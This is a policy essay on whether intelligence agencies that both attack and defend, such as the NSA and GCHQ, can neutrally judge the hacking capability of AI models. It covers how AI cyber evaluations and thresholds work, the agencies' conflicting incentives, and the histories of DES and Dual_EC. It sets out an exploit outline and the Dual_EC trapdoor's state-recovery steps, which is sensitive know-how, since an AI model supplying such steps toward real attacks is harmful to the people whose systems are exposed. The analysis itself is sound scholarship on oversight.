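# Intelligence agencies that both attack and defend as judges of AI cyber risk

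## What the agencies do and what judging AI cyber risk involves

Signals intelligence agencies collect secrets from electronic signals such as phone calls, emails, radar and the traffic between computers. The best known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom. They are also responsible for protecting their own side's networks, so the same organisation breaks into computers and teaches others how to keep intruders out. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which AI models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

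In the 1970s, cryptographers were already asking whether such an agency could be a neutral judge, with regard to the NSA's part in the first public encryption standard.

### Two missions and one skill

The NSA openly claims both jobs. Its web page *Mission & Combat Support* describes a leading role in cryptology that covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The defensive tasks listed there include producing and packaging the codes that secure American weapons systems. Britain provides a better example of equally specific offensive work. When the British government announced its National Cyber Force in 2020, Defence Online listed among the force's operations interfering with a terrorist's mobile phone to prevent its owner from reaching any contacts.

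An agency with a dual mission has to both attack and defend. Its offensive mission is to gather intelligence by hacking or codebreaking, and to support cyberattacks. Its defensive mission is to find and close weaknesses in the systems its own country depends on.

Both missions need people who can find flaws. For example, a program might copy each incoming message into a space with room for 256 characters without checking the message's length. A longer message spills over into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who designs the overflow carefully can make the computer run instructions of their choosing. Such a message is called an exploit. The repair is a line of code that checks the length. Attacker and repairer both have to notice the missing check, which takes the same training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks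 in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an AI model that can identify a vulnerability for an attacker can also identify it for a defender, who then patches it.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to work on it. If agency staff find one in a common phone operating system, they can tell the manufacturer, who will repair everyone's phones, including those of terrorists. Or they can keep quiet and use the flaw, which leaves all those phones vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. A government's choice between the two is called an equities decision, after the US government's term for the stakes that different departments hold in the outcome. No general rule settles the choice, which depends largely on how many of the country's own citizens run the software, how valuable the target is, and how likely someone else is to find the same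 flaw.

### How the NSA and GCHQ are organised

The NSA is reorganising, so any description of it may soon be out of date. Since October 2019 its defensive mission has had its own Cybersecurity Directorate, alongside a much larger signals intelligence operation. The directorate was never purely defensive. Shortly before it opened, KXCV (2019), a public radio station, reported that it would bring together the agency's full range of cyber capabilities, including offensive ones. The NSA's recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, lists "combined defense and offense operations" under cybersecurity. In September 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that new centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence would replace the existing directorates and be fully working by January.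 The report relied on unnamed sources, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment. In November, Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) still described the centers as being set up. Paul Nakasone, who led the agency from 2018 to 2024, said the overhaul was probably necessary but thought its success would depend on how it was carried out, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026).

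On this plan the agency's elite hackers, a recently revived unit called Tailored Access Operations, would probably go to the global intelligence center and the defenders to the cybersecurity center. Matishak does not report which center would test AI models, but all five answer to the NSA director. General Joshua Rudd took that post on 20 March 2026 and, according to INSA's *GEN Joshua M Rudd USA*, took over US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in cyberspace, on the same day. Cyber Command's budget request for "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The reason given in the budget papers is the need to sift large volumes of data and respond to threats faster than people can, which sounds at least as much like defence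 as attack. Even so, the official who rules on whether a model is too good at hacking also leads a command that wants AI for its own cyber operations.

Britain separates its cyber attackers from its defenders more than the United States does. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles defence, and has a public face, its own chief executive and staff who help businesses and public bodies recover from attacks. It describes itself as a part of GCHQ, formed in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service. The National Cyber Force, which sits outside GCHQ, carries out disruptive attacks. According to its *About us* page, it draws its people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service SIS and the government's defence laboratory, and its commander reports jointly to the director of GCHQ and a general at the Ministry of Defence. But the separation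 is limited, because GCHQ's director is responsible for the NCSC and shares responsibility for the National Cyber Force, and GCHQ itself also collects intelligence.

### What a cyber evaluation consists of

A cyber risk verdict is an official judgement of how capable an AI model is of finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and of what should follow from that. It is normally based on an evaluation, in which testers set the model tasks, score the results and compare the score with a threshold. Somebody then decides about release, access or a public warning. Despite the score and threshold, people have to use their judgement at every stage, even if they have no wish to bend the result.

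Testers begin by choosing tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit for it, or taking over a test network. Much of this work happens in "capture the flag" exercises, where the model has to break into an isolated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it got in. A cyber range imitates a whole network, and the model must get a foothold, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to the next. The Frontier Model Forum lists weaknesses in both formats. Training data may include published solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles, and ranges usually contain no defenders to notice and remove an intruder. Both weaknesses make a model look more dangerous than it is. Old benchmarks make models look less dangerous than they are once strong models all score near the top, because the scores no longer reflect further gains in ability. A controlled trial gives one group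 of people the model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compares their results. This measures how much the model helps human attackers but reveals little about what it can do alone.

The score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. Testers who want to know the upper limit of a model's ability give it hacking tools, tune its instructions and sometimes train it further. The Forum notes that nobody has standardised these methods, which makes results from different developers hard to compare. The number of attempts allowed can also change the score. If a model succeeds at a certain break-in once in every ten tries, a tester who counts single attempts will report a success rate of 10%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or roughly 35%. The lower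 figure is more relevant when a single failure would get the attacker caught, and the higher one when the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Someone then has to decide how much capability is too much. The companies in the Forum have mostly converged on two questions: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significantly" means, which leaves room for different thresholds. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold was whether a model would help a moderately skilled user, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive work, to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's was whether a model could find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before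 defenders could find and patch them. Meta's threshold therefore depends on how fast defenders work, and a model could cross Amazon's without reaching it.

Nearly every company also treated the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger, but that marker soon became outdated. In June 2026, Breaking Defense reported in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. If the strongest models can all find zero-days, whoever sets a threshold has to choose a harder test, perhaps based on how many they find, in which systems, or at what cost.

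Most of the companies' thresholds have little to do with highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services, the NSA and GCHQ. An assessor concerned with national security has to consider such attackers. Few people outside a state hacking team can estimate how much a model would add to one, which is a serious reason to involve an intelligence agency. It is hard to know how the NSA will handle this because its benchmark is classified. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the executive order does not specify which factors will decide the threshold or how much of this the public will learn.

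When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can hold it back or release it to selected defenders first. The same score can support either choice, because a model that finds flaws quickly helps attackers if everyone gets it at once but may help defenders if they get it early. An agency can also warn people. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of the prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in Britain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne attributed this to old, long-tolerated flaws that attackers could now find on a huge scale with AI, rather than to new forms of attack. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gave a two-year horizon for AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, and the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands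 a response* (2026) a month later. At the time of Horne's warning, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The NCSC based its warning on evidence of what AI could do, while another office with the same data might have waited for evidence of harm.

Testers can also discover a valuable vulnerability when they set a model on software in current use. Success on a practice machine with planted flaws produces only a score, but success on real software may reveal a live zero-day. The government then faces an equities decision, which is whether to disclose the flaw so it can be fixed or keep it secret for its own use.

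### What counts as a conflict of interest

This discretion matters more when the assessor has a stake in the answer. Medicine has the best-developed vocabulary for discussing such stakes. The standard account is *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), in which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote about doctors and researchers with financial ties to industry. It separates the primary interest that a professional has a duty to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study, from secondary interests the professional may also have, such as financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest".

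The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on Thompson but defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. This small change is useful because the risk can exist even if undue influence never occurs. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and runs the trial of its new drug has a conflict of interest from the day the trial starts, before there are any results to distort. Owning the shares is legal, and the trial may turn out to be impeccable.

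The primary interest in judging cyber risk is to assess the danger accurately, for the sake of everyone who depends on the systems at risk. The offensive mission adds a secondary interest in having good hacking tools and unpatched targets. Governments pay the NSA and GCHQ to pursue this secondary interest, and it is not shameful.

The offensive mission is arguably not secondary, since the agencies have two duties and must balance them. The National Academies have a separate term for this, a conflict of obligation, in which either duty could plausibly come first. The term fits the equities decision fairly well, but it does not fit the testing of a model. How many machines the model took over is a matter of fact, regardless of how useful the model is to the agency's own hackers. Decisions about release or access fall in between, because a government may properly weigh intelligence value in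 them, provided it knows it is doing so. The danger is greatest when one body both tests the model and weighs the competing interests in the same closed process, because nobody outside can then tell whether those interests influenced the test results.

The National Academies insist that a finding of conflict is a judgement about a situation, and that the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so none of this accuses the agencies of wrongdoing. People in such situations often ask to be judged on their record instead. But the National Academies say that outsiders can seldom establish motives, least of all an institution's, and that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. People can also be influenced without knowing it. A classified benchmark makes all of these difficulties worse, because outsiders cannot see the tasks or the scores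 either.

One limit of the medical model is that the NSA cannot disclose its interests as a medical researcher can. Rules in medicine concentrate on money, partly because money is easy to count, and a researcher can declare a shareholding in one line at the end of an article. If the NSA published a list of the zero-days it is keeping, or of the foreign networks it hopes to enter with the help of a new AI model, they would become useless to the agency.

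## How an interest in attack could bias a risk verdict

The NSA cannot publish its interests, so outsiders have to guess how they affect its verdicts. An agency that wants to attack might understate or overstate a danger. It might choose tests or thresholds that suit its own operations, keep findings to itself, use early access to a model to gather flaws, or go easy on a company whose model it relies on. It could do any of these without anyone lying. Each would leave some trace, but nearly every trace also has an innocent explanation.

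### Who gets the credit and who bears the loss

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described much of the incentive problem in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, where he argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless and fraud became epidemic. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that pays when it fails.

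Anderson's paper then considers the director of an American agency with an economic intelligence mission, one of whose scientists has just found a way into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The director's superiors also see the agency's successful operations and give credit for them, whereas foreign successes against American targets will probably stay hidden. This alone could lead a conscientious director to drift towards attack. Anderson thought the pull was stronger in smaller countries, which have fewer citizens to defend and more foreigners to attack, so on this argument it should be stronger at GCHQ than at the NSA.

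### Understating a risk to keep flaws open

Unlike Anderson's director, who had one flaw to think about, an agency that judges an AI model has to think about every flaw the model could find. If it announces that a new model is very good at finding holes in office routers, the router makers will hurry to check and patch their code, and may close some holes that the agency's hackers are using, whereas a mild verdict would slow the patching.

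If an agency's interest in attack biased its risk verdicts, an outsider would see official assessments that are consistently milder than those of independent testers, or warnings that omit a class of product later found to have been an intelligence target. Evidence about targets tends to emerge years later, through a leak.

There are reasons not to exaggerate this temptation. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the NSA had a stock of dozens of secret flaws, while most of Healey's audience had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016). Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, written with Healey, recalls that the agency's hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the software's makers to know about them. When the attack and defence directorates could not settle a disagreement, the director decided, according to FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology.

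Some invented numbers show how this bias works. Suppose an agency gains intelligence worth 10 units a year by keeping a flaw secret. Each year there is a 10% chance that somebody else independently finds the flaw, and the attacks that follow would do 300 units of harm to society. The expected harm is 0.10 × 300 = 30 units a year, three times the benefit, so the agency should disclose the flaw. But if it counts only a quarter of the harm, because it is responsible for military networks and not for hospitals or small firms, it sees an expected harm of 7.5 against a benefit of 10 and keeps the flaw secret.

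Now let AI raise the yearly chance of rediscovery to 40%. The expected harm to society becomes 120, and even the agency's discounted share of it is 30. The agency discloses, without having become any more public-spirited. More generally, it keeps a flaw whenever

*v* > *w* × *p* × *H*

where *v* is the yearly value of the flaw, *w* the share of the harm that the agency counts, *p* the yearly chance of rediscovery and *H* the harm. With these figures society wants disclosure once *p* passes 3.3%, and the agency only once it passes 13.3%. The bias changes the decision between those two rates and nowhere else.

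Under the formula, an agency that counts all of the harm but puts the chance of rediscovery at 2.5% also arrives at 7.5 and keeps the flaw. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an agency that keeps a flaw is indifferent to the public or overconfident that the flaw will stay secret. Actual rediscovery rates are disputed, so an overconfident estimate is hard to disprove.

### "Nobody but us"

This sort of overconfidence is known in the trade as NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", the belief that only one's own agency can find or use a given weakness. In *Nobody But Us*, the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan explains why American intelligence came to need it. In the Second World War, attack and defense rarely conflicted, because the Germans enciphered messages on Enigma and the Americans used a different machine, SIGABA, so breaking one did nothing to weaken the other. Today governments,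 terrorists and ordinary citizens use the same operating systems and phones, so a weakness left open for spying on an enemy also leaves people at home exposed. NOBUS offers a way to handle this conflict by blocking the kinds of interception that others can manage and keeping the kinds that are too hard for anyone else.

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the best-known version of the test. He said the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get a weakness patched if exploiting it still takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers. Other American advantages of this kind include access to the cables that carry the world's traffic and legal power over the companies that store its data. Knowledge of a software flaw that an adversary is unlikely to find is a less secure advantage.

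In 2001 Anderson imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each of which turned up on average once in a billion hours of testing. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year would find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year would have only about a 1% chance of finding that same bug within the year (the figure in the paper is 10%, apparently by mistake). Anderson concluded that attack is easier than defence. The same arithmetic made it seem reasonable at the time to keep a flaw secret and expect that others would not find it, because different testers find different bugs.

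But that reassurance holds only while testing hours are scarce. On Anderson's assumptions, a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery corresponds to about 105 million hours of testing by outsiders, and a 40% chance to about 510 million. Going from 10% to 40%, as in the worked example, therefore takes roughly five times as much testing, which is a modest increase when anyone can run many copies of the software that does it. The assumption that everyone searches at random probably also makes hoarding flaws look safer than it is. People who use the same few models may well look in the same places, and an agency that finds its flaws with a commercial model should expect the model's other customers to find many of them.

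Outsiders are already finding the sort of flaw that NOBUS assumed they would miss. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes AI agents that search commercial programs as shipped to customers. The researchers used them to find 39 zero-days in Windows, including eight in kernel drivers, which run with the system's highest privileges. They reported all 39 to Microsoft and received $203,000 in rewards. Even a cheap tool that is right about only one suspected flaw in five will overwhelm the people who handle the reports if enough copies run without stopping, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the 2025 total. According to Semafor, the best open-source models are less than a year behind the leaders, so keeping the strongest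 models away from adversaries delays them for only a limited time.

Other kinds of NOBUS ("nobody but us") advantage survive AI. Dave Aitel's *Nobody but us* (2014) lists seven ways to get one, the first being a key that only the agency holds. Skill at finding missing length checks does not give a model that key or the agency's access to cables. But AI does weaken the argument for keeping ordinary software flaws secret, which is the source of most of the bias toward understating risk.

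### Overstating a risk to keep a capability scarce

If individual flaws go stale sooner, an agency has more reason to keep to itself the model that finds new ones. An agency with a very capable model that its targets lack has a NOBUS advantage, and a severe risk verdict helps preserve it by limiting who else gets the model. Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, observes that the June order lets an intelligence agency help decide which outside organisations get the most capable models early. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

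Restricting a model that is no more capable than those already in circulation would suggest bias, especially if the agency expands its own use of the model while telling others to wait. But a careful defender with no interest in attack might do much the same to give software makers time to patch. If the predicted attacks then never came, nobody could tell whether the restriction had prevented them or the danger had never been that great.

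An interest in attack gives an agency reason both to understate what a model can do, so that nobody hurries to patch, and to overstate it, so that few people get the model. Someone who knows only that the NSA has such an interest cannot tell whether its verdicts are likely to be too mild or too harsh, and so cannot correct for the bias by adding a safety margin. The two incentives might even offset each other and produce a verdict that looks moderate but has little basis in the evidence.

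Which pressure is stronger probably depends on who already has the model. Restricting an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, achieves very little once it is out, so the agency's remaining interest is in slow patching. If the model is closed and the agency uses it, the agency gains more from keeping it scarce. A suspicious outsider could therefore check whether the agency rates a closed model as more dangerous than an equally capable open one. The government's testing programme will not provide that comparison, because the White House told developers in August that it would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

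### Choosing the tests and keeping the results

A tester can also bias a verdict without misreporting any scores, by choosing what to measure. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in router software but poor at taking over a whole network unaided. It would be cleared under a threshold based on network takeovers but not under one based on router flaws. An agency whose hackers depend on routers has a reason to prefer the takeover test, and can defend that choice on good grounds.

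The bias could also arise by accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order has agencies assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Testers who want to know how a model could help their own hackers will write different tasks from testers who want to know how a criminal could use it against a rural hospital. If the first set of tasks already exists, an agency may use it to judge the model's danger because nobody has time to write the second.

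An outsider might detect this bias by noticing that two models with similar public scores got different treatment, or that the threshold had moved, but secrecy makes both hard to see. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Hickok adds that researchers and smaller companies cannot tell how consistently the agency applies the threshold, though she grants that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect.

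Even an accurate verdict can do harm if it is kept secret. A finding about what a model can break is most useful to an attacker while the other side doesn't know about it. Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a letter, Senator Ted Budd takes this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The wording is loose, though, and might give the director power only over the threshold. Budd was writing about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian AI testing body inside the US standards institute NIST, had been told to stop publishing its test results.

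When a body that used to publish its findings stops, that is about the clearest sign outsiders will get that it is withholding some. It does not reveal the motive, because the body may also want to keep a detailed account of what a model can break away from criminals.

### Early access and dependence on suppliers

An agency that gets a model early can run it on widely used software and store the flaws it finds. The head start may be short (the order allows up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model), but an intruder who gets in during that time can stay after the flaw is patched. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", Defense One reported. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency has used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software,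 which could serve either attack or defense.

Chinese law gives the government early knowledge of software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes a rule, in force since September 2021, that requires software vendors in China to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days and bars researchers from publishing details until a fix exists. Under that rule the vendor at least knows about the flaw, but when an intelligence agency finds one with a model it is testing, the vendor learns of it only if the agency chooses to report it.

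A shortage of such reports would be the evidence of hoarding. The June order created a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, which the law firm Wiley calls "Gold Eagle" in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Suppose the NSA ran a strong model on common software for three weeks and reported a handful of flaws, and the vendors then got the same model and found hundreds in the same programs within days. Someone should then ask whether the NSA had found more flaws than it reported. But outsiders could make that comparison only if the clearinghouse published how many flaws each contributor had sent in and the NSA disclosed what it had scanned.

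An agency that uses a model in its daily work could lose access to it if the agency's own risk verdict is harsh. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). A month earlier, officials had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they were finalising a classified contract to preserve the agency's access to Anthropic's products, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain threat. That label shows that a government customer can judge a supplier harshly, but the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude while it struggled to find a replacement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

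An agency's leniency toward a supplier would be visible if the supplier's models repeatedly passed where rival models with similar scores failed, or if verdicts softened around the time contracts were signed. A national security directive from June encourages agencies to buy from several companies, which makes them less dependent on any one supplier. However, an agency that buys from every leading developer has some reason to be lenient toward all of them.

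### The case for letting attackers judge

People who break into networks know from experience what works. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) recounts in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's elite hackers, gave a public talk in early 2016 on how to keep people like them out. Joyce said that stealing passwords was a more productive and less risky way into big corporate networks than using zero-days. Someone who had only read about hacking might fill an AI benchmark with zero-day puzzles, but a tester with Joyce's experience would also want to know whether a model can trick an employee out of a password and then stay in the network unnoticed. The remark also weakens the suspicion that the agency relies on hidden flaws and would skew a verdict to protect them.

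The argument is stronger because there are few alternatives. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, that is, to test them by attacking them as an adversary would. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the government's cyber expertise as more widely spread, with much of it in the defence and homeland security departments. The NSA can add knowledge of what foreign hackers are trying now, which a civilian office cannot get by hiring good engineers. The agency makes this case on its page about its AI security centre, where it promises to draw on intelligence to defend against adversaries' techniques. Some of that intelligence comes from the offensive mission, so a tester cut off from the agency's attackers might choose worse tasks.

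An agency can teach defence in public, as Joyce did, and still serve its own interests. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, wondered why the NSA would help its own targets improve their security, and guessed that the answer was NOBUS. If the NSA believes it can get past defences that stop everyone else, it can give good advice without expecting to lose access to its targets.

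The agency is also exposed to the danger it judges. Its director is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems, and during the rush to patch in November 2026 the agency was among the organisations hit by outages that hasty repairs may have caused, as Hendrix and Faler report. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency ran Mythos on its own systems first, before turning to Microsoft's and then exploring offensive uses. In the worked example, the agency counts some of the harm only because of this exposure. It may not count all of it, because an agency that learns of a flaw early can often shield its own machines by switching off a feature or filtering traffic, while everyone else stays open to attack.

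Before becoming director, General Rudd told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he would keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" of the job. Balancing those roles is appropriate when deciding who gets a model, but it should not affect the model's test score.

There is also no neutral assessor to replace the agencies. Developers want to sell their models and, as VandeHei notes, police themselves. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Budd praises it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", so it is not disinterested either. Commercial testers have an incentive to please their clients. Anderson worried in 2001 about Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, because the vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Six years later, Anderson and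 Tyler Moore wrote that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007).

This is a good reason not to disqualify the NSA merely for having an interest, but the other evaluators' interests are easier to allow for. A developer, or a laboratory it pays, will usually lean towards calling a product safe, and readers can discount the result accordingly. If CAISI is unfair, it will probably be unfair to Chinese models, and as long as it publishes its results, other researchers can test the same models and point out the unfairness. Outsiders don't know which way an NSA verdict is likely to lean or what evidence it rests on. The NSA's attack experience strongly qualifies it to design and interpret the tests, but doesn't make up for the fact that nobody else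 can repeat them.

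## Dual_EC and DES: the NSA as adviser on encryption standards

The NSA has advised the US civilian standards agency, now called NIST, on encryption since the 1970s, and outsiders have eventually been able to check some of that advice. Federal agencies must follow the resulting standards, and banks, software companies and foreign governments often choose to, so bad advice can affect nearly everyone. The standards the NSA advised on include DES, a cipher that was well designed internally but had too short a key, and Dual_EC, a random number generator that very probably had a trapdoor.

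### DES: strong tables and a short key

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a payout and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM submitted its cipher to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith, one of the designers, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the NSA gave IBM technical advice.

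DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into part of the text and looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, and a wholly linear cipher is trivial to break, so DES's security depends on the S-boxes. The standard included the tables but not the designers' method for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

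According to Coppersmith, the designers had built the S-box tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that nobody had yet published. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference stays the same whatever the key is. If an S-box usually turned a given input difference into the same output difference, the attacker could follow the difference through the rounds and deduce the key.

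IBM's team chose tables in which any input difference leads to the same output difference for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The pattern that remains most useful to an attacker gets through two rounds about once in 234 tries. An attack has to carry it through twelve rounds, which works about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who discovered the method independently and published it in the early 1990s, estimated that an attacker would need about that many messages. The attack is impractical because a machine holding the secret key would have to encrypt them all.

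Shortly before Biham and Shamir published *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, a book-length account of their method, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. The secrecy served the NSA's offensive mission, and for about 17 years the public could not tell a sound table from a rigged one. The choice between publishing an attack and keeping it secret came up again with the encryption findings of December 2026.

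Coppersmith credits IBM for the tables, but the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten gives some of the credit to the NSA. His report is attached to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review of NIST's work by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. At the least, the NSA knew of the attack and let IBM defend against it.

The key length is harder to defend. Lucifer, the IBM cipher on which DES was based, had a 128-bit key, and according to Felten the length first proposed for DES was 64 bits. The NSA reportedly pressed for 48, and IBM and the agency settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made the search 256 times shorter. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. In 1977 only a government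 or a very large company could have considered buying one.

Felten could find no technical justification for the cut, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and NIST has no written record of the decision. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of the review panel, pointed out that the shorter key made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. NIST judged that 80 bits of security had stopped being enough by 2013. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel calculated from this that, if computing power doubles every 18 months, 56 bits stopped being enough in 1977, the year DES became a standard.

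Strong tables and a short key would suit an agency that wanted a cipher to resist clever attackers but not very rich ones. This motive is only an inference, and the limits of 1970s hardware may explain part of the design. But the key length was published in the standard, so critics could object to it from the start and users could decide whether it was long enough for them.

### How the Dual_EC trapdoor works

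Users of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, had no such warning. Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess. A computer gathers a small amount of real randomness, and a generator uses it to produce as many random-looking numbers as the software needs. Some of these become secret keys, while others are sent unencrypted, for example to label a new connection. An attacker who sees the public numbers must not be able to work out the secret ones.

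Dual_EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which two points can be added to give a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP, which a computer can do quickly. The security of the whole method rests on the assumption that nobody can go backwards and recover s from P and sP. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret 32-byte number s, its state. It produces each block of output as follows:

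1. It computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops two of its 32 bytes and releases the other 30 as output.
2. It computes sP and takes the x-coordinate as the new value of s.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a secret number d and then set P = dQ. That person can break the generator from a single block of output:

1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the two missing bytes. About half of them match no point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates for sQ.
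2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.
3. Run the generator forward from each candidate state and keep the one that matches the next piece of real output.

From then on, the attacker can compute every number the generator will produce, including the secret keys. Anyone without d cannot detect the trapdoor from the output. This is a pure case of "nobody but us" because the advantage depends on a secret number, not on skill or computing power.

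Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how much computing time such an attack would take against TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They did not have the original d, so they substituted their own points in four widely used software libraries. On a small cluster of computers, the attack on a C library made by the encryption company RSA Security took under three seconds. The attack took about an hour on RSA's Java library and between one and three hours on Microsoft's, mainly because their connections usually reveal 28 bytes of a block rather than 30, which leaves many more candidates to try. The version in OpenSSL, a free library, had a bug that stopped it from running.

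### How NIST came to adopt it

The published standard named two NIST employees as its authors, and *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports finding no document from the time that named the NSA as the source. The generator had come to NIST through X9, a private committee that writes standards for the financial industry and charges for copies. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees, emailed Don Johnson, a contractor on the project, to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Johnson added that Q could also have been generated openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it in public. The private key behind Q opens the trapdoor. Kelsey later wrote of not having seen why this mattered. In a draft section on Dual_EC, Kelsey had admitted to reaching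 "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone from the NSA or the committee to check the text.

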